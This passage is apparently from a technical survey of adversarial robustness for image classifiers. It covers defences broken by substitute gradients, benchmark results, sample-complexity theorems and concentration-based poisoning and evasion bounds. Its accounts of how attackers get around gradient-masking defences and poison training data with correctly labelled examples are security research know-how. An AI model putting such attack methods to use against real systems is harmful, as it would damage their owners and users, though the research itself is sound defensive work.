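Without adversarial training, the MNIST network got 99.2% of normal digits right but only 6.4% after a single gradient-sign step. The CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 95.2% with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered this by about eight points. Adversarial training also required large networks, because a boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them, and going around the boxes takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended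 up predicting the same class for every image.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each had been presented, without proof, as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. A network trained with one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

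An attack such as PGD follows the gradient to search for adversarial examples. If the gradient is missing or wrong, the search fails even though such examples still exist. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered this problem with malware detectors in 2013.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, since both round to 96. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD makes no progress. But changing the pixel from 100 to 108 raises the rounded value from 96 to 112, so the defence doubles the change. To get around the rounding, the attacker runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps.

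Some other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, which made the gradient different each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Defences that first passed the image through a long optimisation loop had gradients that shrank to nothing or exploded. Against these, the attack searched only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so it did not need to compute a gradient through the loop.

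These attacks reduced the accuracy of the six defeated defences to between 0% and 9%, not counting any adversarial training that their designers had combined with them. The seventh, which Athalye and colleagues tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it altogether, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. Other warning signs are that a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, or that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.

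### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Researchers measure robust accuracy by counting the images for which their attacks found no harmful change within the allowed range. Attacks can miss harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is either correct or too high. Trying every change is impossible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each can move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are up to 17^3072 versions of the image, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

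A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at ρ = 8/255 and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true figure is known almost exactly. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Newer provable methods lose less clean accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a network with 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its answers are guaranteed correct for 73.2% of images at the smallest of three perturbation sizes and 43.3% at the largest. These sizes are Euclidean lengths, so the results are not comparable with those for 8/255 per pixel.

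Most networks have no useful proof of robustness, and their measured robustness depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break them. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. It includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that uses no gradients, which can therefore expose some defences that hide them. The attacks need no tuning, so the designers of a defence can't weaken them by choosing poor settings.

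The same year, Croce, Hein and others started RobustBench, which ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Their stated reason was that more than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject without making clear which defences worked. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time. Specially designed attacks often break such defences, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Several published defences that met the entry conditions have robust accuracies below 1.5% on the leaderboard, and one has 0.00%.

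A defence can also withstand the four attacks in AutoAttack but fail against another. RobustBench therefore accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For example, MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, which would have been the highest on the list. An attack using the same kind of substitute gradient as in the rounding example then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The accuracy of another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused adversarial images designed for a related network.

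### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The highest published figure appears to be 74.97%, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), but that result was not on the leaderboard.

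| Network | Year | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

(The first row gives RobustBench's results for a version of the 2017 network, which are slightly lower than the original ones.)

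Much of the improvement came from artificial training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real ones, and adversarially trained networks overfit them badly. Eventually, robust accuracy on new images falls even as the training loss continues to improve. The remedy is to train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the same 50,000 images and use it to generate millions more. When Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on real images alone, its robust accuracy was 56.9% and its clean accuracy 77.2%. With nine generated images for every real one, and everything else the same, these rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack. Theoretical work on how many examples a robust classifier needs gives a reason to expect such a large effect.

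More computation brought smaller gains. With the same generated data, Wu and colleagues' mid-sized network reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. A larger network reached 72.17%, and training the mid-sized one three times as long gave 72.52%. Reaching 74.97% took both the larger network and five times the training. Huang and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 71.31% to 72.03%, by also training the mid-sized network to imitate the diffusion model's internal representation of each image.

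Robust networks still make more mistakes on normal images than ordinary networks do. An ordinary network that *VanillaBench* (2026) uses as a reference has a clean accuracy of 99.44% on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues' best network makes more than seven times as many errors. The benchmark also compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy substantially.

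### Whether scale can close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further the same methods could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula of the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Versions of the formula also account for the quality of the generated images. Each training step costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training, because the ten-step attack comes first.

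The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Their best network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. These estimates extrapolate about a billionfold in computation and assume that methods do not improve.

To find out why the limit might be 90% and not 100%, three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 test images on which the attack had succeeded. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the altered image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the other altered test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

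The usual definition of robust error counts a network as wrong if it classifies an altered picture of a horse as a deer, even if people now see a deer too. Leaving out the invalid images, which make up 7% of the test set, raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the valid images. Three raters from the research team are too few to measure the human limit precisely, but the examples show that an alteration of 8/255 can change what a very small photograph depicts.

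### How much of image space a network accepts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric reason why the problem has lasted so long. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images, meaningful or not, that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They then estimate the manifold's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary. For CIFAR-10, this dimension can be at most 3,072.

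To sample the set for "cat", they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the network's probability for "cat", stopping once it passes 90%. This is similar to PGD but without the limit ρ. From many such samples they calculate the variances λ₁, …, λ_D along the principal axes of the data, and then the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. A second measure is based on how much farther each sample's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. In high dimensions the two distances are almost equal. This measure gives only a lower bound unless the number of samples is enormous.

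For a standard network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio is about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The second measure gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. (The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures.)

A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the image and the centre of the set are both random. The squared difference between two random pixel values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random images with 3,072 values each are at a squared distance of about 3,072/6 = 512. If the set extends far enough in d directions, only the other 3,072 − d directions contribute, and the squared distance falls to (3,072 − d)/6, which is 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. In simulations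 with ellipsoids of a more realistic size, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. A change of 8/255 in every value has a squared length of only 3, so the simple model explains the trend but not why such small changes are enough.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. In the more robust networks, the sets had lower dimension and random images had to move farther to reach them. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from robust networks resembled a dog, a horse or a deer. In the examples shown, these recognisable samples came from classes with a participation ratio of about 300 or less.

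Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these dimensions come down to human levels. Their evidence is a correlation. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets, so the experiment does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network more robust. Robustness may instead lower the measured dimension, because the sampling procedure has to move far from the initial noise when small changes barely affect a network's answers.

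For the same reason, the two results are not independent. If the procedure reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so a short distance automatically produces a high dimension. The fixed threshold is also a complication, because robust networks typically give correct answers with only 60% to 70% confidence. Requiring 90% therefore selects images that are extreme for them but ordinary for a standard network. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust even when some of its sets fill nearly all of image space.

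### Larger models

Neither larger images nor pretraining on large collections of data has solved the problem. Salvatore and colleagues studied a standard ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 76.5%, a robust accuracy of 0% and a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Huang and colleagues took DINOv3, a family of large vision models pretrained without labels, and trained the models adversarially on ImageNet. Their most robust network correctly classified 76.30% of normal images and 56.42% of images attacked at ρ = 4/255, half the size used for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on about a quarter of the images that the network classified correctly without it.

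Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a multimodal model that scores how well an image matches a text. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against short descriptions. By adjusting random noise, the researchers produced images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to people. They did the same for a meaningless string of letters, and the participation ratio was above 135,000 in both cases. The experiment did not measure CLIP's resistance to small changes, and CLIP dates from 2021, so the result is only indirect evidence about the newest multimodal models.

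### Whether small perturbations are the right problem

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that research on defences studied "toy games" with little connection to security. In the standard game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only imperceptibly. They described four sets of looser rules:

- The attacker may change the input visibly as long as it keeps its content, as with a pirated boxing match.
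- The attacker may choose any input that seems genuine to a person, such as a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant.
- The attacker may choose any input that does a particular job, such as a malicious program that still runs.
- The attacker may choose any input at all.

None of these requires the input to be almost identical to an original. People who hear the advertisement, for example, have no harmless version to compare it with. Larger changes can also be very effective. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack that can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting the hue and saturation of images while preserving their brightness.

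One answer is that research on small perturbations has uses beyond security. RobustBench lists applications in transfer learning, where a network trained for one task is adapted to another, and in making networks easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues had exempted such work from their criticism, which they aimed at papers claiming to improve security.

Another answer is that small perturbations are a minimum test. A defence that fails against changes of up to 8/255 also fails under any looser rules that still allow those changes. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the lack of a strong defence on a data set as simple as CIFAR-10 is a bad sign for much larger models. Exact rules also make a defence's claims testable, which allowed Athalye and colleagues to show that defences failed by their designers' own standards.

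This argument justifies rejecting a defence that fails the test, but passing is only weak evidence that a defence will withstand other attacks. A defence's accuracy can depend even on how the size of a change is measured. Huang and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and its accuracy was 73.68% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. A larger network that Wu and colleagues trained against changes within that Euclidean limit reached 86.06%.

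Bartoldson and colleagues agree with part of the criticism. They want benchmarks to exclude altered images that people can no longer recognise as the original class. That would bring benchmarks closer to the content-preserving attacks described by Gilmer and colleagues, but it would still rule out larger changes such as cropping.

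## How many training examples a perturbation-resistant classifier needs

In the worst case, learning a classifier that withstands perturbed test inputs takes at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary PAC learning. Two papers proved this in August and September 2026. Until then, the best general bound was exponential in the VC dimension. For particular distributions, though, robustness can require much more data, and finding a robust classifier may be computationally impractical.

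In this model, the training examples are clean. The learner is given, for every input x, the set U(x) of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x at test time, such as all points within distance ρ of x. A mistake on any member of U(x) counts towards the robust error. If some rule in the class has zero robust error, the learner must achieve robust error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise, its robust error must be within ε of the lowest in the class, with the same probability.

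### Two clusters that one example can separate

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples ordinary and perturbation-resistant classifiers need on a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √n, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ is at most a constant times n^(1/4). The adversary may change each coordinate of the input by up to ρ.

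One training example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The halfspace with weights w = yx and threshold zero has an error of at most 1% with high probability. Suppose n = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate is five times as large as the signal, but the classifier's score is a weighted sum of all 10,000 coordinates. On fresh positive examples, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it almost never has the wrong sign.

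An adversary can lower that score by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so at ρ = 0.25 the score falls by about 10,200 and the robust error is around one half. Averaging yx over several examples reduces this noise. With three examples, the absolute weights add up to about 24,400 and the robust error drops to about 0.5%.

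The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the dimension n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging reaches a robust error of 1% with order ρ²√n examples, for ρ between ¼n^(−1/4) and ¼. They also proved that no learner can succeed with far fewer, whatever classifier it outputs and however long it runs. If θ is itself a random Gaussian vector and σ is a constant times n^(1/4), a learner with fewer than order ρ²√n/log n examples has an expected robust error of almost 1/2. Apart from the logarithm, robust accuracy requires 10 times as many examples when the dimension is 100 times as large, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

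The proof of the lower bound starts with z, the learner's best estimate of θ from the training data. Given only the training data, fresh positive examples follow a Gaussian centred at z, and fresh negative ones follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred at −z. An adversary who subtracts z from every positive example and adds it to every negative one makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

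This attack is allowed if no coordinate of z is larger than ρ. With m examples, a typical coordinate of z has size √(m/(σ² + m)), which reaches ρ when m is about ρ²σ², or order ρ²√n. The logarithm appears because the largest of n coordinates exceeds the typical one. The adversary doesn't need to see the classifier and uses the same shift for every positive example, so even this simple model has adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

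The number of examples needed depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability slightly above 1/2. One example again gives ordinary accuracy. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example gives robust accuracy too. Without rounding, a halfspace needs about √n examples, up to logarithmic factors, even against much smaller changes.

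Image experiments fit both models. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding step to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, greatly reduced the number of images the networks needed to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The need for more data on CIFAR-10 helps explain why adversarially trained networks overfit there and later gained so much from generated images.

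The additional data can be unlabeled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into mistakes on clean inputs and instability under perturbation, and a learner can measure the instability without labels. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that, for Gaussian and two-valued data, more training examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

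### How perturbations change the VC dimension

To obtain a guarantee that holds for every distribution, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) defined an adversarial VC dimension in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. It is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the rules in the class produce every possible pattern of robust successes and failures. If this number is finite, a learner can choose the rule with the fewest robust mistakes on the training data, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the adversarial VC dimension.

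Perturbations of bounded size leave the dimension of halfspaces at n + 1. Once the weights are suitably scaled, the worst perturbation lowers every example's score by the same amount, and this constant shift does not let halfspaces produce more patterns.

For other classes the adversarial dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. One example is a class of rules on the points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, where each rule labels exactly one point positive. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two points positive. Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1, and the correct label of both (−1, 1) and (1, −1) is negative. A rule makes a robust mistake on either point if the adversary can move that point to the one the rule labels positive.

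| The rule's positive point | Robust mistake on (−1, 1) | Robust mistake on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1) | Yes | No |
| (1, 0) | No | Yes |
| (1, 1) | No | No |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial dimension is at least 2. The same construction in k dimensions gives an adversarial dimension of at least k, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

Perturbations can also make learning easier. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, the learner need only consider the two constant classifiers. If one of them is always correct, a single labeled example is enough to identify it.

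### A class on which every proper learner fails

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that growth of the adversarial dimension can make learners fail if they must output a rule from the class. An example has 300 points, all correctly labelled +1 and far enough apart that their sets of perturbations do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these points, the class contains one rule that wrongly labels one allowed perturbation of each chosen point −1 and labels everything else +1.

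The VC dimension is only 1 because no two rules share a flaw. To label two inputs in all four ways, the class would need one rule that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1. Those two rules would share the first input as a flaw.

Suppose that 200 of the 300 points occur, all equally often, and that the learner isn't told which. One rule has all of its flaws near the 100 points that never occur, so its robust error is zero. The learner gets 100 training examples, which include at most 100 of the 200 points. A proper learner has to output a rule with 100 flaws. The best it can do is place them all near points that are not in the training examples, but at least half of those points occur. On average, at least 50 flaws are near points that occur, for a robust error of at least 50/200, or 25%.

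Montasser and colleagues repeated the construction for every sample size and combined the resulting classes into one, which still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner and any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some rule in the class has zero robust error on that distribution.

An improper learner can succeed on the 300 points by taking a majority vote over any three of the rules. At most one of the three is flawed at a given input, so the vote labels every input +1.

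The 2019 paper extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension d. Its learner finds robust rules for many small groups of order d training examples, then boosts these rules until their majority vote is right on every allowed perturbation of every training example. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs order d·d*/ε examples if the class contains a perfect rule. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of rules in the class for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. For halfspaces d* is of the same order as d, but in some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. Whether robust learning needed exponentially many examples in such classes remained open until 2026.

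### Voting over random halves of the data

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed d* from the bound. When the class contains a rule with zero robust error, order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, whatever the perturbation sets are. Without such a rule, the learner comes within ε of the best robust error in the class using order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Neither bound can improve by more than a constant factor, because ordinary PAC learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

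Their learner works as follows when a perfect rule exists:

1. It tosses a fair coin for each training example and keeps the example if the coin lands heads.
2. It finds the rule in the class with the fewest robust mistakes on the examples it kept.
3. It does this for every possible outcome of the coin tosses, which means all 2^m subsets of the data.
4. It labels a new input by a majority vote over all of these rules.

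To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one example at a time, form the vote from the other m − 1 and test it on the example they removed. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust mistake. They prove that q is at most 60d, for any sample on which some rule in the class makes no robust mistakes. The proof compares two counts of subsets:

1. For each of the q examples, fix one allowed perturbation that the vote got wrong. Call it the witness.
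2. Half of all subsets omit a given example, and these supply the voters in its test. At least half of the voters were wrong about the witness, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a rule that gets it wrong.
3. On average, then, a subset's rule gets at least q/4 of the q witnesses wrong. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of all subsets produce rules that get q/5 or more wrong.
4. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q witnesses when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 wrong answers must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
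5. A rule trained on a subset that includes an example is right on all allowed perturbations of that example, and so on its witness. Every subset behind the pattern in step 4 must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

Combining the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger d once q reaches 60d.

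This count does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets. A single rule may misclassify some perturbation of almost every input, as the rules in the 2019 construction can. But an adversary attacking the vote has to find one perturbation that at least half of the rules misclassify, so the proof needs only one witness per example.

In a random sample, every example is equally likely to be the one left out. The expected robust error of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For the 2019 class with VC dimension 1, about 600 examples are enough to bring the expected robust error down to 0.1, although no number is enough for a proper learner. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take the majority of those votes.

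A simple majority vote is too crude when no rule in the class is perfect. The learner instead computes the share of rules that predict +1, averages this share over votes trained on different numbers of examples, and uses separate data to choose the cutoff for predicting +1.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had independently proved the result for classes with a perfect rule slightly earlier. Its algorithm also takes a majority vote over robust rules, but it uses bagging, a standard technique from 1996 that trains each rule on a bootstrap sample drawn with replacement from the data. When no perfect rule exists, Montasser's bound has additional logarithmic factors.

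### Why both results are true

The 2026 theorems are compatible with the 2018 result on Gaussian clusters. A PAC guarantee has to hold for the hardest distribution, on which even ordinary learning needs order d/ε examples, and the theorems show that perturbations raise this requirement by at most a constant factor. The clusters are one easy family of distributions, on which ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than in the worst case, so robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning without exceeding the worst-case requirement.

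| Setting | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | 1 | Order ρ²√n, up to a logarithm |
| Coordinates of 1 or −1, with rounding | 1 | 1 |
| Every distribution, perfect rule in the class | Order (d + log(1/δ))/ε | The same |
| Every distribution, no perfect rule | Order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | The same |

For halfspaces with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, d/ε is about a million. The clusters need far fewer examples than this, one for ordinary accuracy and a handful for robust accuracy. The theorems therefore do not imply that 50,000 photographs are enough to train a robust CIFAR-10 network just because they are enough to train an ordinary one. The experiments suggest that classifying photographs, like classifying the clusters, takes more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy.

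The guarantee is also relative to the best robust error in the class. If the best halfspace for some task has a robust error of 30%, the learner is guaranteed only an error of at most 30% plus ε. With clean training data, enough examples bring the learner close to this best error even when test inputs are attacked. In Kearns and Li's model of poisoning, by contrast, malicious noise can force an error of η/(1 − η) even if the class contains a perfect rule and the learner has unlimited data.

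The learner must also know U(x), because it has to count robust mistakes during training. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, but much less realistic for attackers such as the video pirate, whose possible changes nobody can list.

### Whether computation is the obstacle

These bounds cover the number of examples but not the running time. The exact version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm trains on all 2^m subsets, though on the order of d* + log(m/δ) random subsets are enough for each vote. Montasser proved that the dependence on d* is sometimes unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through a subroutine that minimises robust mistakes. For every d, some classes have d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, and on these a learner that makes fewer than d* calls to the subroutine can have a robust error above 1/5, however much data it has. At d = 20, d*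 is about 2 million.

Each call to the subroutine may be intractable. It is tractable for halfspaces with a perfect rule and Euclidean perturbations, because a support vector machine can find a separating hyperplane more than ρ away from every training example. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates the subroutine.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, had already argued that computation may matter more than data. They listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the second by showing that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, order log N examples are enough to identify a good one when ε is fixed. They eliminate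 bad candidates much as Angluin and Laird do. The Gaussian clusters give about 2ⁿ candidates, so order n examples are enough.

To support the third reason, they constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly. One coordinate reveals the label, so a halfspace can classify the data, but a small perturbation can erase that information. The remaining coordinates also separate the classes by a wide margin, but only within a hidden subspace, where both classes match many of the averages of ordinary Gaussian noise. A polynomial number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. But most standard training methods rely on statistical queries, Kearns's term for estimates of averages over the data, and any algorithm that does so needs exponentially many queries, even if every estimate is exponentially precise.

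That result does not cover algorithms that examine individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers every polynomial-time learner, under a cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of truly random bits and the other of bits from a generator based on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart, and a classifier exists that withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. In principle, on the order of n examples are enough to identify it. If the assumption holds, however, every efficient learner has robust accuracy close to chance on some tasks of this kind. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

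These tasks prove that computation can be the only obstacle, but both were designed around a secret hidden from the learner, and there is no evidence that photographs contain one. The large gains from generated images suggest that a shortage of data is at least part of the problem with photographs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks generalises better than a single such network. Their proof requires each voter to classify its training examples correctly under every allowed perturbation. Ordinary training does not ensure this, so the poor results of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's ensemble of twelve networks are consistent with the theorem.

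## One theorem for both attacks, and poisoning aimed at a single test input

Concentration of measure, a mathematical fact about long lists of independent random quantities, yields attacks on both training data and test inputs. Changing a few entries turns a typical list into one with almost any property that isn't extremely rare. In 2018 Mahloujifar and colleagues applied this fact first to a test input, treated as a list of parts, and then to a whole training set, treated as a list of examples. Later papers studied a poisoner who knows the test input in advance, and worked out what share of inputs the poisoner can endanger.

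### Coin flips and concentration of measure

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times. About half of all possible sequences have at most 5,000 heads, and 99.9% have at most 5,150. Changing up to 150 heads to tails therefore brings 99.9% of sequences to 5,000 heads or fewer. This is a small change, since two random sequences differ in about 5,000 places.

The set "at most 5,000 heads" is not special. Among sets that hold half the probability, sets of this kind are the hardest to reach. (To reach an even number of heads, for example, one change is always enough.) Michel Talagrand proved a version for any list of n independent parts, which need not be coin flips or have the same distribution. If a set E has probability q, the share of lists that lie more than b changes away from E is at most

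e^(−b²/n) / q

For n = 10,000, q = 1/2 and b = 300, this is 0.025%.

The set can also start much smaller than a half. Suppose E has probability 1%, and that fewer than half of all lists lie within 231 changes of it. The remaining lists then make up more than half of the probability, so by the formula over 99% of lists lie within 231 changes of them. That must include some member of E, which contradicts the choice of the remaining lists. So at least half of all lists are within 231 changes of E, and another 231 changes reach 99%. Talagrand's formula gives a better total directly. To leave at most a share r out of reach, it is enough to allow

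b = √(n ln(1/(qr)))

changes, which is 303 for q = r = 0.01.

### From one input to a whole training set

For the test-time attack, let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so q is its ordinary error. The attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input itself. If the n parts of an input are independent, a spammer who can change 303 features in each message can raise the error of a filter with 10,000 word features from 1% to 99%. The number of changes needed is on the order of √n, which is 100 here, and the logarithm contributes the factor of three. Greater accuracy helps little, since the spammer needs only 372 changes when the filter's initial error is 0.01%.

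Earlier papers had proved similar results for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, for Gaussian inputs and for strings of random bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended them to every concentrated distribution, but with worse constants. For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 and Euclidean distance, a classifier with 1% error becomes wrong on 99% of inputs at ρ = 4.65/√n, which is 0.047 for n = 10,000.

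For the poisoning attack, the list is the training set and each of its m parts is a labelled example. The learner is deterministic, and the adversary wants a fixed bad outcome, such as misfiling one particular email. E is the set of all correctly labelled training sets that lead to this outcome, and q is the probability that clean data fall in E. The adversary looks at the actual training set and replaces as few examples as possible to turn it into a member of E, so every replacement is correctly labelled.

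With m = 1,000,000 training examples and a bad outcome whose initial chance is q = 1%, replacing 3,035 examples, or 0.3% of the data, raises that chance to at least 99%. If the initial chance is one in a million, reaching 99% takes 4,292 replacements. If the limit applies only to the average number of replacements, an average of about 1,500 is enough to make an outcome with q = 1% certain.

For example, suppose a crude spam filter has no evidence about some legitimate message and labels it with whichever class is more common in the training data. If spam makes up 49.9% of mail, a training set of a million messages contains an average of 499,000 spam messages, with a standard deviation of 500, so spam is in the majority in about 2.3% of training sets. An adversary who replaces 2,500 legitimate messages with genuine spam raises that share to 99.9%. Talagrand's formula gives 3,200 replacements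 for the same task, which is not far from the number actually needed. Checking labels would not expose the attack, because every label is right.

The bound for test inputs assumes that the features of an input are independent. Words in an email and neighbouring pixels are not, so the bound may not apply to real data. The bound for training sets needs only independent examples, which PAC learning already assumes, and it holds for every distribution D.

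Both attacks enlarge an existing error, so they do nothing if q is zero, and the bound is useless if q is exponentially small. With the million candidate filters from the first section and a million clean examples, the chance of an error above 2% is below 10⁶ × 0.98^1,000,000. The formula then allows the attacker at least 142,000 replacements, or 14% of the data, whereas Kearns and Li's adversary can force such an error with about 2%. The √m attack is therefore much more dangerous to single test inputs than to overall error, because the chance of a mistake on a single input is often not so small.

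### What the poisoner has to know and compute

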